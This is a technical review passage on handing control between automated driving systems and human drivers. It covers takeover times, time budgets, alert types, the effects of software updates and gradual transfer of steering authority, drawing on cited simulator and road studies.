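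CORDIS reports that Mediator could reduce distraction by up to 40 per cent. That matches the relative fall in Linköping, where the absolute fall was less than half a percentage point. The same report estimates that Mediator could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions in Germany in 2019, assuming the system is 50 per cent effective.

Participants understood their duties no better with Mediator's display and became just as tired. However, a simulator study by Borowsky and colleagues found that a trivia game helped supervising drivers stay aware of the road, although neither questionnaires nor physiological measurements showed any difference in fatigue.

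A smaller road study tested more of the decision about who should drive. Seven professional drivers each made ten one-hour trips in a car that assessed the state of its own automation. Fiorentino and colleagues judged its overall reliability good but its distraction warning too sensitive, and they describe the results as exploratory.

### When an update changes the car

All these methods need an accurate estimate of what the car can do, and a software update can make an old estimate wrong, for example by introducing a fault. Barry, writing for Consumer Reports, describes a Volvo XC90 whose driver crashed in May 2025 after an update affected the brakes. In October 2025, some Jeeps lost power on the road after a failed update. Both manufacturers fixed the problem with another update.

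An update that works as intended can also leave a driver unprepared. Suppose a car hands back control before each motorway interchange, and its driver has come to rely on that as a cue to look up. If an update lets the car handle interchanges itself, as Ford plans for the next version of BlueCruise, the driver loses that cue, even if they are still supposed to supervise.

Improvement also leaves drivers with less experience of the car's mistakes. If an update reduces errors from one every 100 kilometres to one every 5,000, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year with the system will see three errors instead of 150. Three are too few for the driver to learn where the next is likely. The driver may also still expect mistakes where the car no longer makes them.

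Some owners deal with this by testing each release themselves. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta described trying every update on the same stretches of road. If the system repeatedly did something very bad on one stretch, the driver stopped using it there until the next update. Another Full Self-Driving user, quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), described having to cautiously relearn what the system could do after each update.

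This is sensible, but it mainly catches frequent faults. If a car mishandles a junction one time in five, it has about a one in three chance of completing five test runs without a mistake. Rarer faults would take hundreds of runs to find, and the next update may arrive before those runs are finished.

A car that adapts to its driver has to relearn the driver's habits when its own abilities change. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a driver profile stored before such a change can mislead both driver and car. For example, a car may have recorded that its driver always takes over before roundabouts. Once an update lets the car handle roundabouts, the driver may stop preparing to take over, but the old profile would still predict a prompt takeover. The paper calls for long-term trials that include such changes and check whether drivers recognise the new limits. It also recommends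 making changes to the software and the driver profile traceable, so that researchers can find out why a driver has become less ready.

### How owners learn about changes

Many owners never properly learn what their car can do. For *How do Car Owners Familiarize and Adapt to Unfamiliar Vehicle Technologies?*, Uhlving, Høye and Weyde interviewed six industry experts and eight drivers and concluded that drivers learn about assistance systems mostly haphazardly. Many don't check which systems an unfamiliar car has. The sample is small, but the finding fits the survey evidence that drivers often misjudge their own cars' features.

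Researchers usually study new-car owners, who may at least get an explanation from a dealer. AAA Foundation's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) notes that used vehicles make up most American passenger-vehicle sales, and that people also drive cars they don't own. Someone who borrows a car may know the model well but be used to an older version of its software.

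Training at the time of sale goes out of date with the first update that changes how the car drives. Release notes help only if the driver reads them, and the person who installs an update may not be the next to drive. It would be better for the car to explain a change to each driver while parked, and to leave a new ability off until that driver turns it on. The explanation should cover what the driver still has to do. For example, if the car can now handle interchanges but the driver must keep watching throughout, the explanation should include both facts.

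### Whether adaptive switching is too unpredictable

The main objection to adaptive automation is that drivers can't see the estimates behind it. They can learn that a car always hands back control before a tunnel, but it is much harder to learn when the system will classify them as too tired, especially if its estimate changes from minute to minute. Frequent switching would also create more chances for mode confusion.

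Mediator limits the number of modes, which gives drivers less to remember, but participants in Linköping were still less likely to know their duties in Stand-by and Time to Sleep than in manual driving. Ten said they worried that people might not know what each level meant. Each participant had only two drives, so practice might help.

Engineers can also prevent rapid switching with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching one way and the other. Suppose a car scores a driver's fitness from 0 to 1 and gets 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.47 in successive minutes. With a single threshold at 0.5, it would change its decision every minute. If it offers to take over only below 0.4 and offers control back only above 0.6, none of these scores would trigger an offer. But hysteresis also delays the offer to take over when a driver is really getting worse, because the car waits until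 the score falls below 0.4. Vermunt instead discouraged switching by giving the planner a penalty for each change of level. Neither method should delay a response when the automation itself is failing.

Asking for the driver's consent removes much of the surprise, but it works least well for the drivers who most need help. In one part of the Linköping study, a loud alarm sounded until participants pressed a button that kept moving around a touchscreen. The car detected their distraction and offered to drive. Fiorentino and colleagues report that the experimenter had to prompt 24 of 42 people to accept, compared with 7 of 44 when the car made an offer only because more automation had become available. Yet participants strongly agreed afterwards that they would use automation more if a car offered it when they were distracted. The alarm probably kept many of them too busy to respond.

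Mediator only recommends ordinary switches, but it can enforce emergency actions without the driver's consent. A sensible compromise would fix the conditions in which the system may drive and let it adapt only within them. Drivers could then be sure, for example, that the car would never drive itself through heavy rain, and the car could still use its estimate of their tiredness to decide how early to wake them.

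## Asking the driver to take over and how much time to allow

When the system needs the driver to take over, it sends a takeover request, which has to come early enough for the driver to put down what they are doing, make sense of the road and act. A car that has 16 minutes' notice of heavy rain can wake its driver gently, but one that detects a crashed vehicle in its lane may have only seconds, because its sensors can't detect the wreck from much further away.

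### From the request to the first deliberate input

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h while its driver reads a phone. The sequence below follows *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, but the timings are invented.

1. The car detects a stationary vehicle in its lane, seven seconds ahead, and can't get past it without help.
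2. It sounds a chime and shows a message. It may also start to slow down.
3. After 0.8 seconds, the driver looks up.
4. After 1.9 seconds, the driver has dropped the phone and has both hands on the wheel.
5. The driver sees the stationary vehicle, checks the mirror and decides to change lanes.
6. After 2.9 seconds, the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

The takeover time is 2.9 seconds. Researchers commonly treat an input as deliberate once the steering angle passes 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10 per cent of its travel. Smaller movements may come from the driver just taking hold of the wheel or resting a foot on the pedal.

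Some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel, which would give 1.9 seconds in this example. This measures physical readiness, but a driver can grip the wheel before knowing why they need to take over. Earlier studies also found that the time people need to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore stopped timing at the driver's first deliberate input, which reveals more about how long the driver took to think.

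Drivers can also be slow to take the wheel when nothing is urgent. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Forster and colleagues in which people reading a magazine looked back at the road within 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

The 2-degree and 10 per cent thresholds can record a takeover too early or too late. A startled driver may jerk the wheel past 2 degrees without having decided anything. On a straight, empty road, a driver who has taken control but doesn't yet need to act may not pass either threshold for some time. Drivers can also start to steer before they have worked out what is wrong, which is one reason takeover times are much shorter than Norman's ten seconds.

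### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. A takeover could be a button press, steering or braking. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

The longest of those averages, 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Its participants had no reason to hurry, so the average is weak evidence of how fast they could have responded. The shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from another experiment, in which people had to brake for a bright red stop sign.

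To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
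| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Urgency has a large effect on takeover time because how quickly drivers take over depends on their motivation as well as their ability. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, which is usually sensible. A longer takeover time can therefore mean that the driver is preparing properly.

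A handheld device delays drivers because they have to put it down and move their arms back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all where takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

Practice makes many published average takeover times shorter than they would be for unpractised drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of their responses came after they had learned what to expect. An owner whose car makes its first urgent request after six months without any is more like a participant on the first trial, who takes about a second longer to respond than on the second.

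Traffic gives drivers more to check before they act. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds, so traffic mattered much more than age. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they don't have to. But one study found no effect of traffic, and in another, older people who were reading took about 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones.

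Several of these conditions often occur together. Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which the effects multiply. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent request with sound when the driver is doing a visual task with their hands free. A handheld device raises that to 2.71 seconds. If the driver must also take other road users into account, the model's coefficients give about 3.25 seconds.

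### Why California's test drivers responded so quickly

Takeover times measured in real automated cars look much more encouraging. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 1,143 takeovers during tests on California's roads from 2014 to 2017. The average time for each of the four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues' review gives an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found an average of 0.83 seconds in earlier California data.

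The figures exist because California at first required manufacturers to report how long a human took to resume control, as *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains. The people in those cars were trained test drivers, so their reaction times are a poor guide to those of ordinary motorists. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* defines a disengagement as a handover to a "safety trained human operator". According to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), companies trained these drivers to disengage the system if they felt at all uncomfortable.

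The drivers' job was to supervise the car, so they should already have been watching the road when the automation disengaged. Some had probably decided to take over before then and weren't waiting for a request. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, human drivers started 86 per cent of disengagements on average, sometimes out of caution, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). The share may have been different in earlier years.

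Liang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that real cars and simulators give different results. This may partly explain it, since only five of the 129 studies in the older review used a real car. But the California drivers also differed from simulator participants in their training and in what they were doing, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using simulators. The average of 1.14 seconds is a reasonable estimate for an alert professional, but it would be dangerous to assume that somebody reading a phone in a level 3 car could respond as quickly.

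### What the driver has left after taking over

A driver who has just touched the controls still has to avoid the obstacle. The time budget therefore has to cover more than the takeover time:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The time budget is how long the car would take to reach the system's limit after the takeover request if it kept its speed and lane. With a budget of seven seconds, a car at 120 km/h would travel 233 metres before reaching that limit.

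| Takeover time | Distance covered before the driver acts | Takeover buffer | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.89 s | 96 m | 4.11 s | 137 m |
| 6 s | 200 m | 1 s | 33 m |

The 2.89-second average comes from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which made seven seconds the usual time budget in later research. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops a car from 120 km/h in about 69 metres. The average driver could therefore stop well before the obstacle. The slower driver would hit it at about 87 km/h, unless they had space to steer around it or the car had already started to slow down.

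A manufacturer can't always give the driver more time to take over. At 120 km/h, the car would have to detect an obstacle from 333 metres away to give the driver ten seconds, and from 500 metres to give 15. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors or warnings sent between vehicles. Tunnels and motorway exits are easier because the car can find them on a map and ask the driver to take over well in advance.

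Lower speeds help too, because the car travels less far while the driver prepares to take over. Mercedes gives drivers ten seconds to resume control, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). At Drive Pilot's American top speed of 40 mph, a car covers about 179 metres in that time, less than the motorway car covers in seven seconds.

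### Why the average is a poor design target

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most responses are fairly quick but a few are very slow. Nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but a driver who is asleep, confused or putting away a laptop may take a very long time.

Ten drivers might take 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 4.0 and 7.8 seconds to take over. Their average would be 2.89 seconds, the same as in the example above, and seven would be faster than that. If a designer added a four-second buffer to the average, the budget would be 6.89 seconds. Nine drivers would then have at least 2.8 seconds left after taking over, but the tenth would reach the obstacle before touching the controls.

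A designer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take to respond, but experiments measure this poorly. If a dangerously late response happens once in every thousand requests, an experiment with 500 takeovers has about a 60 per cent chance of not recording one. Researchers also sometimes leave drivers who never respond out of the average, because they have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from the most extreme responses, and that their own analysis can't be used to propose a safe time budget.

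Across the studies, conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. A handheld phone may therefore delay the slowest drivers by considerably more than the average delay of 1.33 seconds.

### Where the six-second buffer comes from

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues offers a starting point for choosing a buffer. They calculated the buffer in ten studies by subtracting the typical takeover time from the recommended time budget. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds.

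The average buffer is calculated correctly, but it depends a good deal on one study, which recommended 15 seconds and so has a buffer of nearly 12. Without that study, the average falls to 5.3 seconds. The other buffers range from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. Three of the ten recommendations were for "at least" or "more than" the number used in the calculation.

The recommendations, and any average of them, also depend partly on which budgets the researchers tried. Of the 11 studies in the review's table of time budgets, nine compared more than one budget, and six of those nine recommended the longest they had tested. A team that compares only four and seven seconds can't tell whether ten would be better still.

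The table below shows the studies that reported a separate mean takeover time for each budget.

| Speed | Budgets tested | Mean takeover time for each | Recommended budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
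| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s | At least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s | 15 s |

In most of these studies, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. This complicates the formula, because changing the budget also changes the takeover time. In the first row, the researchers added two seconds to the budget, but drivers took 0.79 seconds longer to act, so the buffer grew by only 1.21 seconds. A designer who measured takeover times with a five-second budget and then added a larger buffer would get less buffer than planned.

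Six seconds is therefore a reasonable value to start testing with, but the review provides no evidence that it is enough for drivers who are slow to take over or for difficult manoeuvres.

### Whether a driver can have too much time

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality follows an upside-down U as the time budget grows. With very little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time improves the takeover up to a peak, after which it slowly gets worse, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing.

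Researchers have repeatedly found that drivers take over more safely and steadily when they have seven or eight seconds to do so than when they have four or five.

There is less evidence that the curve falls at longer budgets. Wan and Wu tested budgets from three to 60 seconds and considered ten seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues cite their study as evidence that very long budgets add little safety, which supports a curve that flattens more than one that falls. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one. J. Zhang and colleagues did find signs of a fall when they tested a two-stage warning, in which drivers get one signal to prepare and a second to act. Satisfaction was highest with seven seconds between the signals, and with nine seconds people paid more attention to their other task.

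These results needn't conflict. A driver who hears "motorway ends in 45 seconds" can plan around it, but may take an unexplained chime for a mistake when nothing is visible ahead. A long time budget probably works better if the car explains the delay and reminds the driver as the limit approaches.

The experiment in the 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues leaves the falling side untested, although it looks like a direct test of the buffer. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that participants did beforehand. Everyone avoided the crash. Results were best with a buffer of five to six seconds, with almost no difference between five and six.

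Every request in the experiment came seven seconds before the crash, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the driver's takeover time. Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds had taken over within one or two seconds. They may have done well because they were skilled or had an easy situation, so giving a slower driver the same buffer might not produce the same result. Nobody had a buffer longer than seven seconds, so the experiment can't show that too much time does harm. On average, participants wanted more time even with the longest buffers.

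Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the curve is uncertain. They describe it as a qualitative relationship and call for simulator experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long. For now, the risk of giving drivers too little time is much better established than the risk of giving them too much.

### Sound, vibration and visual alerts

A visual alert works only if the driver looks at it. Favaro and colleagues alerted 40 people in a simulator with both a sound and an icon on the car's 10.2-inch central screen when the automation switched off. Half said afterwards that they had not seen the icon. With only the icon, those drivers might not have noticed the problem until the car began to leave the bend.

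Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and vibration in the seat can reach someone watching a film with the volume up. Yoon and colleagues compared the three kinds of alert and their combinations in an experiment included in the 2026 review. The table gives the mean takeover times.

| Alert | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
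| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded faster to every combination of alerts than to any single alert, but three signals were not clearly better than two. The best pair saved about half a second compared with a visual alert alone, which is about 17 metres of travel at 120 km/h. This saving is useful but smaller than the variation between drivers, whose response times had a standard deviation of about a second in most conditions.

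The gap between sound alerts and visual-only alerts was only about 0.2 seconds here, far below the 1.41 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. Their figure comes from five or fewer studies, and the gap probably depends on how easy the visual alert is to miss. Once an alert includes sound or vibration, they consider its exact form less important than whether drivers are prepared and have practised.

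Combining alerts also helps when a driver misses one of them, a benefit that average takeover times don't show. A deaf driver may not hear the chime, and a driver leaning forward may not feel the seat vibrate. A visual alert can also explain what is wrong, which a beep can't. Alerts that indicate a hazard's direction did not shorten takeover times in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, but they might still help drivers steer the right way.

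Researchers are still studying new signals. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) examines when to give reminders that combine smell with sound. Smell seems better suited to preparing a driver for a planned takeover than to an emergency, because it takes time to spread and clear.

### Requests that adapt to the driver

If drivers differ so much, a car could time its request to suit each one. It would predict the takeover time, add a buffer and send the request that far in advance. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would get more notice than one looking at an empty road.

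The car has to make this prediction before it sends the request. Liang and colleagues consider traffic conditions and sensors on the steering wheel and pedals well-tested sources of information, while heart rate and similar signals are still at an early stage. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, so the buffer has to be long enough to cover the error. If the car predicts two seconds and adds a five-second buffer, a driver who actually takes six seconds has only one second left to avoid the obstacle.

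The 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues proposes a rule for setting the time budget, based on its participants' preferences. The car predicts how long the driver will need to take over, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error in matching the budgets participants wanted was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. But participants generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would also have come closer. A fairer test would compare the rule with a fixed budget of, say, nine seconds.

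The rule also has an awkward jump. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, gets only 8.40. In a later review, the team expects slower drivers to need longer buffers, because the same things that slow them down also make the manoeuvre harder. A designer could easily remove the jump, but would still have to find out whether the buffer should grow or shrink as predicted time increases.

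*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies, one varying the timing of the request and the other the display. In the first, 37 people received requests four, eight or 12 seconds before the automation stopped. In the second, 29 people saw the request either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the steering wheel, always seven seconds before a collision. While the car drove, participants searched for shapes on a screen, typed city names or watched for red dots. The researchers recorded participants' gaze in both studies and their brain activity in the first.

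Based on their results, Gomaa and colleagues suggest giving drivers more time to take over and using a windscreen display when the situation is complex but not hazardous. They suggest giving less time and using the lower display when there is a hazard in simple surroundings.

The second suggestion needs caution. The study that varied the timing had no hazards, and the study with hazards kept the timing fixed, so neither tested a short time budget in a dangerous situation. The two studies also defined complexity differently. City streets were the complex setting in the first study because of their traffic, but the simple setting in the second because of their lower speeds. Participants were in their mid-twenties on average, and they took over by pressing a button, which doesn't show how soon they would have steered or braked.

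Both studies set in advance when and where each request would appear, regardless of the driver's state. The results are therefore useful for choosing what to adapt, but a car that adapts to its driver in real time could introduce new problems. If it asks 12 seconds ahead on Monday and five seconds ahead on Tuesday, a driver who has learned to finish a sentence before looking up may not be ready in time. A car could avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum warning time and only adding to it.

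### When a quick response is a poor one

In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, people with a five-second budget took over 0.79 seconds sooner than people with seven seconds, but at 120 km/h they had 97 metres left when they acted, compared with 137 metres for the slower group. Judging by takeover time alone would favour the shorter budget even though it left drivers less distance. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* notes that Gold and colleagues also found that some interfaces made drivers react faster but act less well.

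Zhang and colleagues also note that several of the studies they combined recorded fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when people had little time or a demanding task. A short takeover time may be a sign of an emergency, and a system that regularly produces very short ones may be issuing its requests too late.

The driver's first input can also be the wrong one. In the simulator study by Favaro and colleagues, 78 per cent of participants responded by accelerating and steering instead of braking, and about a third of them later remembered braking. All but one of the 40 participants thought they had stayed in their lane, although 69 per cent of the takeovers ended with the car drifting out of it. Drivers' accounts of a takeover therefore can't replace measurements of what the car did.

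A single measurement of the car's movements can mislead researchers about how well a driver took over. Many judge a takeover by how close the car came to hitting the vehicle ahead. A driver who brakes violently may do well on that measure but give the following vehicle very little time to stop.

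## Passing the steering at once, in steps or by sharing it

The takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, but the driver may steer unsteadily for a while after that. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, cite three earlier studies as evidence that drivers need up to 15 seconds to steady the car's path. At 120 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in that time. The takeover buffers in Liang and colleagues' review averaged six seconds, so a driver given that long could reach the obstacle while still drifting within the lane. Earlier warnings would help, but designers can also change how the system hands over the steering.

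### Steering that has changed since the driver last held the wheel

Some of the unsteadiness comes from a change in how the car responds to steering, however attentive the driver is. If a driver switches on the automation at 40 km/h in a queue and takes the wheel back at 110 km/h, the same turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much faster, and the driver has not felt that change build up.

In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) imitated this change in a real car. According to a Stanford University news report (Kubota, 2016), 22 people drove a 15-second course on a track, with a straight and a lane change, then took their hands off the wheel while the car drove itself back to the start. They did this four times with normal steering, ten times with altered steering and six times with normal steering again.

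The most important change was to the steering ratio, which went from 15:1 to 2:1. Turning the steering wheel by 15 degrees turns the front wheels by one degree at 15:1 and by 7.5 degrees at 2:1.

The researchers told the drivers about the change in advance and let them try out the steering on the straight. Their lane changes still differed significantly from their earlier ones, and they wobbled the wheel to correct for turning too much or too little, but nobody missed the turn. When the normal ratio came back, the drivers turned the wheel too little. This after-effect is the best evidence that their movements had adapted to the altered steering, because inattention alone would not explain the direction of the error.

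The change was large. If the tyres didn't slip, the sideways acceleration from a given wheel angle would grow with the square of the speed, so going from 40 to 110 km/h would multiply it by about 7.6, though most cars respond less strongly than that at high speed. Going from 90 to 110 km/h would multiply it by only 1.5, so a driver who hands over and takes back control on the same motorway should have much less to relearn.

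Russell and colleagues also changed the steering torque, the turning force a driver feels at the wheel, and drivers didn't need time to adapt. This is encouraging for designs that return control by gradually changing the force on the wheel, although a heavier wheel is easier to get used to than one that is steering somewhere the driver doesn't want to go.

### Predicting a bad takeover in the first seconds

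If a car could tell early that a takeover was going wrong, it could keep helping. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model for this purpose in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, using 1,312 takeovers by 41 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car approached roadworks in the leftmost lane at 100 km/h and gave the driver between four and ten seconds' notice. Beforehand, drivers watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. Pressing the brake switched off all the automation at once, and drivers then had to slow down and merge to the right, where traffic was travelling at 80 km/h.

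More than a quarter of the takeovers seem to have ended in a collision. The researchers tested their model on 200 collisions, which they say were 57.3 per cent of the total, so there must have been about 349 in all. The scenario was deliberately hard, so this share is not an estimate of the collision rate on real motorways.

The model is a simulated driver with three human limits. It misjudges distances, gives extra weight to objects approaching fast, and acts up to two seconds late. While a real driver steers and brakes, the software estimates how strong each limit must be to best explain the last half-second of driving. It then runs the simulated driver three seconds ahead and issues a warning if that driver crashes.

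Sun and colleagues compared it with a simulated driver without the three limits and with a simple forecast that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and direction. The table shows the share of the 200 collisions that each method predicted in time.

| Method | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver model with human limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
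| Driver model without them | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Constant speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

In one of these cases, the driver braked about a second after the request, 190 metres before the roadworks. Judged by takeover time alone, this was an excellent response. The driver began to change lanes 100 metres later and, 9.4 seconds after taking over, hit a car coming up from behind in the next lane. The model predicted the crash 2.6 seconds before it happened.

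These lead times are impressive, but the test included only takeovers that ended in a collision. A system that warned all the time would have scored 100 per cent. Until the researchers report how often the model predicts crashes that don't happen, a car should not resist its driver's steering because of these warnings.

Sun and colleagues also found that unusual values in the model tended to coincide with unusual eye movements, which they take as evidence that the model tracks the driver's state of mind. But one of their rules classes gaze as unusual in 35 per cent of all moments before any smoothing, and any overlap counted as a match, so many matches could be due to chance.

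### Three ways to return the steering

With an immediate switch, the system stops steering as soon as the driver presses a button or the brake. It is clear who is steering, but the driver gets no help during the unsteady seconds that follow.

In a stepwise return, the system gives up its authority in stages. It might hold the lane firmly for a few seconds, then push back only when the car nears a lane marking, then stop assisting. The driver can get used to the wheel while the system limits the effect of mistakes.

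With shared control, the driver and the system turn the same wheel, and each can feel or measure the other's force. A stepwise return uses shared control for a few seconds, but a car can also share the steering for a whole journey. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, which describes a system developed by the steering supplier JTEKT, compares shared steering to riding a horse. The rider uses the reins to show the horse where to go, but the horse also watches the path and can avoid danger by itself.

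A simple formula covers all three designs:

total torque = driver's torque + a(t) × system's torque

Torque is measured in newton metres (N m). The system's control authority at time t is a(t), which falls from 1 to 0 during a transfer to the driver. An immediate switch lowers it all at once, and a stepwise return lowers it in stages or gradually. Permanent shared control keeps it between 0 and 1.

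Suppose a car is going round a long left-hand bend, and holding the lane takes a steady 3 N m to the left. At first the system supplies all of it. The car then returns the steering to the driver at a constant rate over five seconds, so a(t) = 1 − t/5. In the last column of the table, the driver instead pushes left with 2 N m while the system tries to push right with 3 N m. The torques are invented.

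| Time | a(t) | System supplies in the bend | Driver must supply in the bend | Total when they push in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 | 3.0 N m | 0 | 1.0 N m right |
| 1 s | 0.8 | 2.4 N m | 0.6 N m | 0.4 N m right |
| 2 s | 0.6 | 1.8 N m | 1.2 N m | 0.2 N m left |
| 3 s | 0.4 | 1.2 N m | 1.8 N m | 0.8 N m left |
| 4 s | 0.2 | 0.6 N m | 2.4 N m | 1.4 N m left |
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | 3.0 N m | 2.0 N m left |

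The gradual return has a clear advantage in the bend. An immediate switch would require the driver to supply all 3 N m at once, and a driver who supplied only 1 N m would run wide. With the schedule, 1 N m is more than enough after one second.

The schedule could also hide the fact that a driver is barely steering, because a real system pushes harder as the car drifts from its path and can make up for the driver until its authority has almost gone. The car should therefore check that the driver is doing a growing share of the steering, and stop reducing its own share if the driver isn't.

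### When the driver and the system push in opposite directions

The last column might describe a driver who has seen debris that the system has not detected. The driver pushes left to avoid it, and the system pushes right to stay in the lane. The system's push is stronger for the first 1.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 46 metres in that time, still turning away from where the driver wants to go.

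The driver could overcome the system sooner by pushing harder, but the car may then swerve much further than the driver intended. A push of 4 N m gives a net torque of 1 N m to the left at the start. If the driver keeps pushing just as hard while the system's authority fades, the net torque rises to 4 N m.

A gradual return therefore needs to let the driver take full control quickly. The car could set a(t) to zero as soon as the driver pushes firmly against the system's torque. In the example, the total would jump from 1 N m right to 2 N m left, which would jolt the car, but in the direction the driver chose. Fading the system's torque out over a fraction of a second would soften the jolt.

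The formula does not include whether the driver or the system is right. If the driver is drifting towards a car in the blind spot, the system's resistance could prevent a crash. JTEKT's software changes its planned path to take account of the driver's intention, so that the two stop pushing against each other. According to *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, tests in a real car by "several drivers" showed smooth steering with less effort. The post explains the idea but gives no figures, so it offers limited evidence that the approach works.

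### Letting the driver's steering set the pace

A fixed schedule returns control at the same rate whether the driver is coping or struggling. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) proposes making authority depend on both time and how closely the driver follows the intended path.

Their scheme doesn't scale the system's torque directly. It treats driver and system as two players in a game, each choosing how to steer so as to keep its own cost low. If only one kind of error counted, each player's cost would look roughly like this:

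cost = ∫ (Q × error² + R × torque²) dt

The error is the distance from the intended path. Q sets how heavily that error counts, and R sets how heavily steering effort counts. A player with a high Q corrects errors forcefully, but has no reason to correct them if Q is zero. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of steering strategies in which neither player could lower its cost by changing only its own steering.

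Control passes from one player to the other as the software changes the two values of Q:

driver's Q = α × driver's maximum Q

system's Q = (1 − α) × system's maximum Q

Here α measures the driver's authority, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the driver takes over, the reverse of a(t). Shehmar and colleagues compared six ways of setting it. Four were a sudden step, a straight line, an S-shaped curve and a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Another held α at 0.5 throughout the transfer. Their own adaptive version uses the size of the driver's errors:

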